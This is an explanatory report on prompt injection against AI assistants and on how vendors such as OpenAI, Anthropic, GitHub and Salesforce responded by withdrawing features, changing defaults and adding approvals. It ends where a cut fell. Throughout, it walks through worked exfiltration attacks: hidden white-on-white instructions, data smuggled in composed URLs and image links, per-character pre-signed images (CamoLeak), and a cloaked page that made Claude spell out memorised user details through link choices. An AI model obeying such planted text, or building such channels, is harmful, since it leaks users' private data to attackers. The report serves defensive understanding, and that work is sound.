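# Feature withdrawal, safer defaults and user warnings as responses to prompt injection

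## How prompt injection works and what vendors can do besides fixing it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker puts instructions where the software will read them, and the model acts on them as if its operator or user had given them. Vendors respond by training their models to ignore such instructions and by changing the product around the model. They remove a feature, ship it switched off, let administrators turn it on or off, warn users, or ask users to approve actions before the software takes them.

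In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an AI system reads while working for someone else, and that user is the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's screening tool to approve it for interview. The model treats the line as part of its job. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to make a model break its vendor's rules.

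### From a web page to a stolen email

In a hypothetical attack, Ana has linked an AI assistant to her email account through a connector, which vendors also call an app or a plugin. She asks the assistant to summarise a web page about tenancy deposits. Below the article, in white text on a white background, the page's author has written that the user also wants her latest messages from her bank forwarded to a certain address. The assistant's software fetches the page and passes all its text, including the white text, to the model with Ana's request. The model outputs a call to the connector to search for messages from the bank. The software runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is working on. The model then outputs a call to send an email with the messages in its body, and the software runs that too. Finally, the model writes a good summary of the article, and Ana doesn't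 notice that her messages have been sent to someone else.

The mail search is a read action, which fetches data from a connected service. Sending the email is a write action, which changes something in the service or sends something out. Security researchers call the transfer of private data to an attacker exfiltration. It requires an outbound channel, meaning any route by which the assistant can send data out. Email is one such channel, but a web request can also send data, even though it looks like a way of fetching it. If the model puts the bank messages in a web address that points to the attacker's server, and the software opens that address or loads an image from it, the server records the messages along with the request.

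The researcher Abi Raghuram demonstrated almost this sequence in September 2025 against Notion 3.0, a workplace product with a built-in agent. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* reports that a PDF with white-on-white text led the agent to read a client list, put the companies' names and revenue figures into a web address, and pass the address to its search tool. Many of the published cases are demonstrations like this one. Willison told The Economist that same month that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars this way. Google's June guidance for developers of browser-based agents (Chrome for Developers, 2026) describes attacks on the web as increasingly common but gives no count.

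### The three conditions for data theft

An attacker could steal Ana's mail because her assistant had access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Theft requires all three because the attacker needs data to steal, a way to direct the model to it, and a way to get the data out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) considers an imaginary Email-Bot that a spam message has told to forward the user's inbox. If the bot processes mail only from trusted senders, the spam never reaches the model. If it runs in a test environment without real data, the model may follow the instruction, but there is no real data to steal. If it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, the inbox isn't forwarded to the attacker. These safeguards don't depend on the model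 resisting the spam, provided they are deterministic restrictions, meaning limits that ordinary software rules enforce and that nothing the model is told can lift.

Vendors usually cut the outbound channel. By June 2025 Willison had listed seventeen products and features in which researchers had found the problem, including ChatGPT and Slack, and he noted that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, mostly in this way. An email assistant needs to read email to be of much use, but it doesn't need to load images from arbitrary servers.

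Removing a condition completely is hard. Antigravity, a Google programming tool, was set by default not to open files on a project's ignore list, and one of those files held access keys. When the security firm PromptArmor planted instructions on a web page in November 2025, the model read the file through the command line instead. Antigravity's browser could visit only addresses on an allow-list, but that list included a public service on which anyone can record incoming requests, so the keys could still be sent out. Private data may also be present even if the user has never connected anything, because Willison counts an assistant's stored memories of earlier conversations.

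Prompt injection can also do harm without stealing anything. The white text on Ana's page could have told the model to report that tenants have no right to their deposit back, which requires only untrusted content. OpenAI acknowledges in its help page for Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that switches off a group of features, that an injection can still affect the accuracy of a response. The text could also have told the model to delete the bank's messages, which requires a write action but sends nothing to the attacker. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case found in internal testing of the browsing agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. A browsing agent opens pages, clicks and fills in forms for a user, often inside logged-in accounts. In the test, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the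 agent to send a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive instead. A rule that allowed messages only to colleagues would not have stopped the letter, because the chief executive is a colleague.

Meta tried to cover such cases by widening the last condition to "change state or communicate externally", and advised that an unsupervised agent should meet no more than two of the three conditions in a session. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the change because his own model covered only data theft. He soon added a correction saying that Meta's diagram marked untrusted input plus the power to change things as safe, although that pair can do damage without access to private data. He seems right. The three conditions are a sound test for data theft but a poor one for other harms, such as an agent embarrassing someone by posting publicly under their name, which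 requires no secrets.

### Why vendors do not promise a complete fix

Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which they fix the command in advance and the database treats whatever the visitor types only as a value. An LLM offers no such separation. The software joins the vendor's instructions, Ana's request and the page's text into one sequence of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes, and the model predicts each new token from everything before it. Developers can put markers around the page's text and tell the model to treat what lies between them as data, which is called spotlighting. But in its simplest form the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and Chrome for Developers warns that an attacker who guesses the closing marker can write it into the page, so that the text after it appears to be outside the data. Encoding the page's text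 before the model receives it prevents this but uses about a third more tokens, and the model can still follow instructions in the decoded text.

David C concludes from this design that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He compares the problem to that of a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix a classic confused deputy, but he considers an LLM inherently confusable. Two weeks later, on 22 December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and likened it to scams and social engineering, which also persist. Chrome for Developers says the probabilistic nature of LLMs makes it "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself". Its companion guidance for website owners, updated in September, keeps the substance of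 that statement (Chrome for Developers, 2026).

These statements differ in strength. David C argues from how the models work and hedges his conclusion. OpenAI makes a forecast and adds that it expects to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. Google says there is no guarantee, which is compatible with a very low rate of successful attacks. All of these statements allow for a model that resists almost every attack, so how well a model resists matters.

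Defences against prompt injection had a bad record up to 2025. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking with adaptive attacks, in which each attempt is changed in light of the last. According to Willison's summary, the attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the majority were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The 500 human participants in a competition with $20,000 in prizes defeated all twelve.

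Anthropic has since published a much better figure. In August 2026 it reported a test it had commissioned from a firm called Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, running in a mode where automated checks largely replace user approval. Willison would like to believe the result but asked for more independent confirmation. He doubts the checks could catch an attack in which a software package's routine-looking setup instructions call a second, malicious package.

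The result is the strongest evidence so far that models and their surrounding checks can improve a great deal, but it doesn't rule out successful attacks. If the 720 attempts were independent trials, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% (at 95% confidence). Because the attempts were built from 72 scenarios, they carry less information than 720 independent trials would. At a 0.4% success rate, a planted text that assistants read ten thousand times would work about forty times. Most of the twelve defences in the earlier paper had also looked nearly perfect until someone attacked them adaptively.

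### Responses that leave the model as it is

Some incidents do come from an ordinary flaw that can be fixed. In 2025 researchers at Noma Security found that Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, would load images from a web domain that Salesforce had trusted and then let expire. They registered the domain and received customers' sales contacts on their own server. Salesforce fixed that flaw by correcting its list of trusted domains. Ana's case has no such flaw, because the connector, the page reader and the email function all did what their designers intended.

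Training the model affects only one step in her case, which is whether the model searches her mail after reading the white text. To find attacks to train against, OpenAI built an automated attacker, an LLM trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator plays out what the browsing agent would do and returns a full trace, and the attacker revises the injection and tries again. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that worked. This makes the mail search less likely, but if it still happens, everything after it proceeds as before.

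Feature withdrawal removes a capability from a product, for everyone or for a class of users. Removing any one of three capabilities can stop the attack in Ana's case. Without web reading, the assistant never receives the white text. Without the connector, it has no mail to search. Without sending (or the opening of composed addresses), the messages stay in her session. Honest users also lose whichever feature is removed.

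A default setting is the state a feature is in until the user changes it. If the vendor ships the mail connector switched off, the assistant can't access Ana's mailbox through it until she switches it on. After that, she is as exposed to prompt injection as she would have been if it had shipped switched on. A cautious default therefore protects people who never wanted the feature the most.

With an administrator control, an organisation decides which features, connectors and actions its members may use. Ana's employer might allow the mail search but block sending, or forbid the connector altogether. This can give the decision to someone better placed to make it. Willison remarked that Notion's connectors left the choice to end users, who were unlikely to understand the threat. The organisation also takes on part of the security work. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says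 that a provider that runs an agent platform is generally responsible for the security of the service, while the customer decides what data the agent may reach and when someone must approve its actions.

A warning leaves the technical path of the attack unchanged and can help only by influencing what Ana does before she types anything. OpenAI's advice to Atlas users included staying logged out when a task did not need an account, and avoiding broad requests such as telling the agent to review all email and do whatever was necessary. Staying logged out could have helped someone in Ana's position by keeping her mail out of the agent's reach. Avoiding broad requests would not have helped, because a request to summarize one page is already about as narrow as a request can be.

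An approval prompt asks the user to allow a specific action before the assistant takes it. In Ana's case, it would most naturally appear just before the email is sent, showing the attacker's address. By then the assistant has already read the bank messages, and OpenAI points out that approving the sending step neither undoes a sensitive read nor prevents disclosure through another permitted route. The trigger for the prompt also matters. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that Chrome's agent must get confirmation before visiting sites on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, but "will try to pause" before a purchase or a message. The list is a deterministic restriction, but Parker does not describe the attempt to pause as one. In both cases the user makes the final decision, and Meta lists blind confirmation by the user as one way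 its own scheme can fail.

Risk managers name four ways an organisation can respond to a risk. It can avoid the risk by giving up the activity, reduce it by making harm less likely or less severe, transfer it to another party (which does not necessarily make it smaller), or accept it knowingly. The risk that remains after a measure is called residual risk. David C applies the term to prompt injection and adds that an LLM may be the wrong tool for a system whose security cannot tolerate the residual risk.

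## The retirement of ChatGPT plugins and of the Atlas browser

OpenAI has closed two products that let ChatGPT read outside content and act on it: plugins, launched in March 2023, and the Atlas browser, launched in October 2025. Researchers had demonstrated prompt injection attacks on both. But OpenAI explained each closure as a product decision, and ChatGPT can still do most of what the two products did.

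### The theft of an email through two plugins

A ChatGPT plugin was an early form of connector, usually to another company's service. The developer wrote a description of what the service could do and how to call it. The user chose which plugins to enable at the start of a conversation, and ChatGPT's software added their descriptions to the model's prompt. The model then selected which plugin to call and when. Expedia, Slack and Zapier, which links online services to one another, were among the first companies to build plugins. OpenAI ran two plugins itself, a web browser and a tool for running code.

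When OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins, it reported that its testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to "perform sophisticated prompt injection", send fraudulent emails and misuse the information they received. It released plugins gradually, starting with a small group of developers and paying subscribers, and restricted the two it ran itself. The code tool had no internet access, and the browser could make only GET requests, which fetch pages, so it couldn't submit forms. OpenAI wrote that the browser's limit reduced certain safety risks but didn't eliminate them.

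In May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT call Expedia's plugin and search for flights, although the user had only asked it to open the page. A flight search does little harm, so he looked for a plugin with access to private data and found Zapier's. Users connected it to their accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act in a person's account at another without receiving the password. With the plugin enabled, ChatGPT could read their email.

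Rehberger describes the attack in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on his blog Embrace The Red. The victim asks ChatGPT to open a web page through WebPilot, a third-party browsing plugin. Text on the page instructs the model to fetch the victim's latest email through Zapier, summarise it in 20 words, and append the summary to a web address on the attacker's server. The model then opens that address through WebPilot, which sends the summary to the server. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called this the first working attack he had seen that stole private data through ChatGPT plugins.

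As in Ana's case, both plugins worked as their developers intended. Rehberger called the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send a command to a different site. He pointed out that anyone who can place text on the page can plant the instructions, even if they don't own it. OpenAI's restriction on its own browser would not by itself have prevented this kind of theft, because the attacker gets the data through an ordinary page fetch.

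### Zapier's confirmation step and OpenAI's rule

Zapier promptly added what Rehberger calls an authenticated confirmation, in which Zapier checks that the approval comes from the account's owner. A confirmation link in the chat would have been simpler but less safe, because the model can open links. An attacker who can make it fetch an email can also make it open the link that approves the fetching. Relying on the model to ask for permission is no safer, because an attacker can instruct it not to ask. ChatGPT sometimes asked on its own initiative, and Rehberger's planted text included an instruction not to.

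The confirmation therefore had to depend on something outside the conversation that the model could not supply. This made the confirmation a deterministic restriction, although it still relied on the user to refuse a request they hadn't made, and it protected only Zapier's plugin. Rehberger wanted OpenAI to build protection into ChatGPT itself, so that by default no plugin could trigger another. He also wanted users to see which plugin the model was about to call and what data it would send, and possibly to be able to edit the data first.

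OpenAI told developers that it would reject any plugin submitted to its store that did not require the user to confirm before it took an action. Each developer then had to build the confirmation, and OpenAI's reviewers had to check for it.

Rehberger soon found signs that they were not checking. In *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, also on Embrace The Red, he reports going through the 445 plugins OpenAI had approved at the time. He found 51 that used OAuth, which he took as a sign that a plugin could probably act as the user and might reach personal data. He tried a few of these and found more that a web page could misuse. His result shows that the rule had gaps but not how common they were, because he doesn't say how many plugins he tried.

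Chat with Code, one of the vulnerable plugins, connected ChatGPT to GitHub, a site where programmers store their projects. In Rehberger's demonstration, a web page made the plugin switch all of a user's private repositories to public. That is a write action, the kind the rule was meant to bring to the user's attention. Rehberger had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times over several months, with little or no response. He had also written to plugin developers, but some never answered, and some of the web addresses they had registered with the store did not work.

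OpenAI removed the Chat with Code plugin after what looks like an accident. A Reddit user who had enabled it and a link-reading plugin reported that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue (a public or private note attached to a project) without being asked. The subject reached the front page of the forum Hacker News, and a few hours later OpenAI took the plugin out of the store because it did not ask for confirmation, as Rehberger recounts in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*. The timing suggests that OpenAI acted because of the publicity, after Rehberger's own reports had not led to the plugin's removal, though it may already have been looking into the plugin.

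This removal was a feature withdrawal on security grounds. The plugin had broken OpenAI's rule, and nobody could use it afterwards. The removal did not address the other vulnerable plugins, and even perfect enforcement of the rule might have left users' data exposed. In cross-site request forgery, the attacker can make the victim's browser send a command but usually cannot see the reply. With plugins, the reply goes to the model, which the attacker is directing and can use to send data out in several ways. Rehberger therefore warned that actions that only read data were at risk too. A developer who took "action" to mean only a change could ask users to confirm every change and still let a web page steal their email.

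### OpenAI's reason for ending plugins

By the end of 2023 OpenAI was steering developers towards GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people can set up for a particular purpose with instructions, files and tools, without writing code. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* reports that OpenAI took plugins off ChatGPT's home screen on 6 November and, shortly before Christmas, emailed plugin developers to ask them to turn their work into GPTs. OpenAI then announced that it would retire plugins. From 19 March 2024 users could no longer install plugins or start conversations with them, and existing conversations stopped on 9 April.

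In a notice quoted in KnowTechie's *OpenAI replaces ChatGPT plugins with more advanced GPTs*, OpenAI said it decided to retire plugins "based on the adoption of GPTs by both users and builders". It counted a little over 1,000 plugins in the store, compared with hundreds of thousands of GPTs.

Earlier evidence suggests that plugins had disappointed OpenAI as a product. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in an interview that they lacked product-market fit, meaning not enough people wanted them in that form. OpenAI later asked the publisher to take the interview down. In June 2023 Willison wrote that the remark matched his own experience, because he used ChatGPT's browsing and code tools every day but had not made a habit of using any other company's plugin.

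Gizmodo suggested that OpenAI's preference for GPTs "may" also have had to do with security. It pointed to researchers who had told Wired that plugins could expose chat histories and personal information or let attackers run code on a user's machine. The article, published before OpenAI announced the wind-down, cites nobody at OpenAI to support this inference by the journalist.

On 13 March 2024, six days before new plugin conversations ended, the press reported that the firm Salt Security had found flaws in plugins that could have let attackers take over users' accounts. *Critical Security Flaws in ChatGPT Plugins Exposed User Data and Accounts* (2024), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, records that the flaws had been fixed and that nobody had confirmed an attack using them. The move to GPTs had begun four months before the news came out, so the news can't have prompted it.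 But the flaws were fixed before they were reported, and OpenAI may have known about them for some time, so the dates don't rule out a role for security.

Security is unlikely to have been the main reason. OpenAI told users that GPTs, the replacement, had "full feature parity" with plugins, according to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*. A company that withdraws a capability because it is too dangerous doesn't normally advertise that the next product has all of it. OpenAI could have considered GPTs a safer way to offer the same thing, but it did not give that as its reason. The evidence supports only the conclusion that OpenAI removed one plugin for breaking a safety rule and ended the plugin system, by its own account, because people preferred something else.

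### From GPTs back to plugins

The switch to GPTs narrowed the path that Rehberger had used, at least for a while. Timms (2026) recalls in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* that in 2023 a user could enable three plugins in one conversation and watch the model pass data from one to the next. He writes that some of this was lost because each GPT was a silo. Timms is a co-founder of Drag, which sells a ChatGPT plugin, so he has an interest in the subject.

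The separation was incomplete, because a GPT can have both web search and actions, which are calls to outside services that its builder has defined. If one of those services holds a user's mail, the same conversation can contain hostile text and private data. OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT* mentions two features that reduce the exposure: ChatGPT may ask the user to approve an action before it runs, and GPTs don't use saved memories or previous conversations. However, in ChatGPT on the web, a user can bring a GPT into an ordinary conversation, and the GPT then receives whatever that conversation already contains.

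OpenAI then rebuilt a general system for connecting ChatGPT to other services. In 2025 it introduced connectors for work data such as email and files. In October it launched apps, which outside developers could build (OpenAI, *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK*, 2025). It later renamed the connectors apps as well. It opened submissions from outside developers on 17 December and, VentureBeat reported, promised to review each app before listing it.

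On 9 July 2026 the App Directory became the Plugin Directory, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, and existing app connections carried over. A plugin is now a package that can contain skills (written instructions for a task) and one or more connected apps. OpenAI plans to retire most GPTs on 11 December 2026 and is helping their creators move to plugins.

Many more services have since become available. Zapier's original plugin closed with the others, but the company now offers a replacement based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools. Zapier advertises access to more than 9,000 apps and 40,000 actions. In October 2026, OpenAI added a plugin for Apple's iCloud Mail to every ChatGPT plan, including the free one.

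The new system has safeguards that the 2023 plugins lacked. Most importantly, ChatGPT itself can now show the user an approval card before an app acts, so confirmation no longer depends on each developer to build it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need review. The card is close to the platform-level protection Rehberger had asked for. Administrators can also switch apps off for their organisation.

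OpenAI now also tells developers, in its *Security & Privacy* guidance, to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers, to check every input there even when the model supplied it, and to request only the access they need. Zapier made the same assumption in 2023 when it stopped trusting ChatGPT to relay the user's consent. Some plugins also carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge, but users could easily overestimate what it means. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes the badge review as covering quality, reliability and usefulness, and warns organisations that the badge does not replace their own security review.

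Some of the old exposure to prompt injection has returned. Several apps can again work in one conversation, which restores most of the chaining that GPTs had interrupted. ChatGPT also uses any installed plugin when it seems relevant to a request, whereas in 2023 the user picked plugins for each conversation. A mail plugin installed for one task may therefore still be available months later, when the user asks about a web page.

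An attack can now also begin with an incoming email. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, eligible users can set up tasks that run whenever a new Gmail message arrives. Rehberger's victim had to ask ChatGPT to open the attacker's page, but with such a task the attacker only has to send an email, which the model may read while the user is away. The task can use only the access the user has granted and pauses if an action needs approval, so the user can still stop some of the actions the attacker requests.

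Requiring approval before ChatGPT sends email would not have stopped the May 2023 attack, which sent the data out through a web address. If a user now lets ChatGPT read from apps without asking, it would probably fetch the email without showing an approval card, and opening a web page is not an app action. Whether the same theft would work today depends on whether the model follows the planted text and on what separate limits apply to the addresses ChatGPT can open. The 2023 Zapier confirmation came before the data reached the model.

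### Three questions about a withdrawal

When a vendor withdraws a feature that prompt injection could exploit, it helps to ask whether the vendor cited security as the reason, whether it removed the capability or only the product, and whether the replacement closed the path attackers had used.

A vendor's stated reason for withdrawing a feature matters mostly later, if the feature returns. If the vendor withdrew it because it was unsafe, others have grounds to ask what has changed. OpenAI never said that plugins had to meet a security condition before returning, so it had none to report on when it opened the Plugin Directory. The reason matters less to the immediate effect of a withdrawal. The move to GPTs interrupted chaining between plugins even though OpenAI made it for other purposes.

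The distinction between a capability and a product matters because an attacker needs the capability. Rehberger's attack required a model that could read a hostile page, fetch private mail and open an address he chose. It did not depend on whether the part that fetched the mail was called a plugin, an action, a connector or an app. A list of retired products can therefore make a vendor look more cautious than it has been.

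Checking whether an attack path is closed requires following a known attack through the new product step by step. Counting safeguards isn't enough, as the example of an approval before sending email shows. Removing Chat with Code closed the path through that plugin, since a web page could no longer use it to publish anyone's code, but a user who had another vulnerable plugin installed was no safer than before.

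### The closure of Atlas

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that Atlas's browsing agent became a "higher-value target" for attackers as it became more useful. Fortune (2025) described two protections that had come with the product. In logged-out mode, the agent worked without the user's account credentials, and Watch Mode was meant to keep users alert while the agent operated on sensitive sites.

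On launch day Willison called the risks of browser agents "insurmountably high" and said he would not trust any of them until security researchers had tested them thoroughly. Within the first week, people showed that a page could plant hidden text in the user's clipboard and that Atlas could treat a malformed web address as a trusted command. By December, Fortune (2025) reported doubts about whether AI agents could ever operate safely on the open web.

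OpenAI didn't cite security, though it could have, when it announced on 9 July 2026 that it was closing Atlas. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* says that the company was moving the browser's agent features into ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, and building on what it had learned. In answer to a question on the page about security updates, OpenAI says that browsers need continuing maintenance and that it doesn't want people to stay on one that may stop receiving it. This is a reason to leave any discontinued browser, with or without an agent. Atlas stopped working on 9 August, less than ten months after its launch.

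The technology press also treated the closure as a reorganisation. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) called it "not a retreat from browsing so much as a reshuffle". OpenAI was merging ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas into one desktop app, a plan the Wall Street Journal had reported in March, and had recently closed its video app Sora. The article mentions that researchers had tricked six AI browsers, including Atlas, into leaking users' credentials. It presents this as a sign that AI browsers are still risky, but does not suggest that it led OpenAI to close Atlas. TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* also reported that the browser was moving into the new app.

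OpenAI kept the capability in the move and in some respects expanded it. The desktop app's built-in browser can visit sites, log into accounts and download files, and it has a password manager. With the user's permission, the app's agent can also work with files and other programs on the computer. Agents can carry out tasks remotely in a separate browser on OpenAI's servers, and there is an extension for people who prefer to stay in Chrome. Running the browser remotely may protect the user's computer from a hostile page, but it doesn't protect an account that the user has logged into there.

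OpenAI told Atlas users that they could export their cookies and passwords to the desktop app. Cookies are small pieces of data that websites store in a browser, partly to recognise someone who has already logged in. A user who moved them might therefore already be logged into the same accounts in the new browser, and an agent working there could reach those accounts without a new login. OpenAI told users to treat cookie and session files as sensitive data, but its warning was about sharing the files with other people.

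Nothing in OpenAI's account of the move indicates that the new browser prevents prompt injection. OpenAI lists multiple tabs, downloads, better navigation and support for logging into accounts as the improvements. The desktop app's agent may well resist attacks better than Atlas's did, because OpenAI has kept training its models against them, but OpenAI could have made the same improvement to Atlas without retiring it.

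Closing Atlas reduced the risk of prompt injection for some people. Someone who had used it as an everyday browser and went back to Chrome without installing the extension no longer had an agent next to their logged-in accounts. OpenAI also advised workspace administrators to find out which members were using Atlas and to review whether the desktop app and the Chrome extension were available to them. Administrators who didn't want a browsing agent on work accounts could leave both switched off.

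## Removing a single capability such as image display, links or memory

A vendor can keep a product and remove only the capability that an attack needs. Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft have each done this by removing something that let an assistant send data out. OpenAI did nearly the reverse when it retired plugins and Atlas but kept most of what they could do.

### How an image or a link sends data out

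Chat assistants usually write their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which a short line can represent a link or a picture. When an answer contains a picture, the user's browser requests it from the address in that line without waiting for a click, so the server immediately receives any data the model has put in the address. The picture can be a single transparent pixel, so the user sees nothing unusual.

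Opening a web page has the same effect, except that the request comes from the vendor's computers. A link that the assistant only displays is less useful to an attacker, since the user has to click it.

By 2024 researchers had found that ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and several other assistants could leak data through displayed images. *GitHub Copilot Chat* (Willison, 2024) describes a similar flaw in GitHub's programming assistant, which could leak code from the editor VS Code. GitHub then blocked images from untrusted domains, which limited this kind of leak but did not rule it out.

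### Claude and the links on fetched pages

Anthropic's chatbot Claude opens web pages with a tool called web_fetch, which Anthropic designed to open an address only if the user had typed it or Claude's search tool had returned it. If planted text told Claude to attach the user's recent answers to an attacker's address and open the result, the software would block the request even if Claude tried to comply. Willison (2025) tested this in September with a page that records incoming requests. He concluded that attackers could not use the tool to exfiltrate data, because it would not open addresses that Claude had constructed.

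However, Claude was also allowed to follow links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul used this to attack Claude through a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and published an account of the attack on 9 July 2026. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) reports that text on the site said AI assistants had to authenticate themselves by finding their user's profile in an alphabetical directory. Claude went through the directory one letter at a time, and the links it chose spelled out the answer in the server's records. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude had in its memory of earlier conversations. The site showed the text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the page would probably have missed it.

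Claude opened only addresses that the rule permitted. It never had to construct one, because Paul had prepared an address for every letter it might need.

By 15 July, Anthropic had fixed the vulnerability by removing Claude's ability to follow links found inside fetched pages. It paid Paul no reward, saying it had already identified the problem internally. The capability had therefore stayed in the product for some time after the company knew how an attacker could use it.

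The loss to users is modest. Someone who gives Claude the contents page of an online manual can no longer expect it to go on to read the chapters. The user has to paste in each chapter's address or hope that a search returns it.

### The arithmetic of a narrowed channel

Suppose an assistant can choose among *k* permitted addresses for each request, and the attacker can see each choice. After *n* requests there are *k*ⁿ possible sequences of choices, so the sequence can carry up to *n* × log₂(*k*) bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With one link for each letter of the alphabet, *k* is 26 and each request can carry about 4.7 bits. Ten requests can carry about 47 bits, which is enough to spell any ten-letter name and more than the roughly 33 bits needed to give every person alive a different number.

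A composed address carries far more data. Anthropic's version of the tool for developers refuses addresses longer than 250 characters, according to *Web fetch tool*. If 200 of those characters could each be any of 64 letters, digits and signs, a single request would carry 1,200 bits.

| What the assistant may open | Bits per request | Requests needed for ten letters |
|---|---|---|
| Any address it composes, with 200 free characters | 1,200 | 1 |
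| One of 676 links, one for each pair of letters | 9.4 | 5 |
| One of 26 links, one for each letter | 4.7 | 10 |
| One of 2 links | 1 | 48 |
| No address that the attacker can observe | 0 | No number is enough |

Anthropic's original rule therefore slowed the leak by a factor of about 250. This helps protect documents, because leaking an email of 3,000 characters would take roughly 3,000 requests, which a user or a monitoring system might well notice. It does little to protect a name, a password or the answer to a question such as whether the user is ill.

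Vendors can also limit the number of fetches. Anthropic lets developers set a maximum but sets none by default. With a limit of five, an attacker whose pages each have 26 links, one for each letter, would get only half of a ten-letter name. The attacker could get the whole name by offering a link for each pair of letters instead, but the number of links needed grows quickly. Getting all ten letters in one request would require a page with about 141 trillion links.

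Removing the capability leaves the attacker no requests to observe, so no information leaks through them, however many links the attacker prepares. In Claude's case, this holds only for links on fetched pages. Claude can still open addresses that a search returns, so an attacker who got a whole set of pages into the search results might extract a little information, though this would be much harder to arrange than a page of links.

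### Image display in GitHub Copilot Chat

Copilot Chat, the assistant built into GitHub's website, had a similar weakness, but images made the leak much faster. In June 2025 Omer Mayraz of the security firm Legit Security found that it would follow instructions in a hidden comment on a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. The attack could affect anyone who asked Copilot about the pull request. Copilot worked with that person's permissions, so it could read their private projects.

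GitHub already had a defence against leaks through images. Its pages carried a content security policy, a set of rules that stops the browser from loading material from unapproved domains. Images from elsewhere had to pass through Camo, GitHub's image server, which fetched an image only if GitHub had cryptographically signed its address. The model could not produce a signature, so it could not create a working address that contained stolen data.

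Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains how Mayraz got round this. He had GitHub sign a set of image addresses in advance, one for each character he might need. His hidden comment then got Copilot to display the images corresponding to the text, in order. His server received the requests in the same order, so he could read the text from them.

By the formula above, an alphabet of about 95 letters, digits and symbols gives 6.6 bits per image. Claude had to make a separate fetch for each letter, but Copilot could put many invisible images in a single answer, and the browser would request them all. A 40-character access key needs 40 images. The signatures reduced how much data each request could carry but barely limited the number of requests. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that Mayraz was able to leak access keys for Amazon's cloud service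 and details of undisclosed software flaws.

GitHub fixed the problem on 14 August 2025 by disabling all image display in Copilot Chat. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* reports that GitHub also blocked the use of Camo to leak users' content. Users lost all pictures in the assistant's answers, including harmless ones such as a screenshot from a project's documentation. Most questions about code can be answered in text, so this was probably a minor loss.

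Disabling images in Copilot blocks every attack that depends on displaying one, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. It doesn't stop the model from following instructions in a hidden comment. It also doesn't prevent two other attacks by Mayraz, in which he made Copilot recommend a malicious software package and show a link that would send him the contents of a private file if the user clicked it.

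### Salesforce's list of trusted addresses

Salesforce restricted where Agentforce could send data after ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack in which researchers registered an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted. They submitted hostile text through a public web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the enquiry, the agent collected the email addresses of other sales contacts and put them in the URL of an image on that domain.

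Salesforce corrected its list of trusted domains and added a rule called Trusted URLs, which Willison summarises as preventing the agent from generating links to untrusted domains. Agentforce users could keep links and images from approved domains, but GitHub's users had no such exception.

Anthropic's rule limited Claude to exact addresses, so each request could carry only a few bits. A domain list fixes which server the address points to but normally leaves the rest of the address free, and the rest can hold a customer's whole record. The attacker receives this data only if they can observe requests to a domain on the list, but one such domain is enough for the channel to work at nearly full speed, as it did in ForcedLeak.

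A domain list is secure only while every entry on it is safe. Somebody has to notice when a registration lapses or when an approved service starts letting strangers receive data. Some vendors' default allow-lists have also failed this way. Removing images altogether avoids this upkeep. The upkeep may be worthwhile for a sales tool whose answers have to link to customers' websites and shared documents, but the organisation that relies on the list should know that the list needs continued maintenance.

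### Diagram links and Microsoft's other channels

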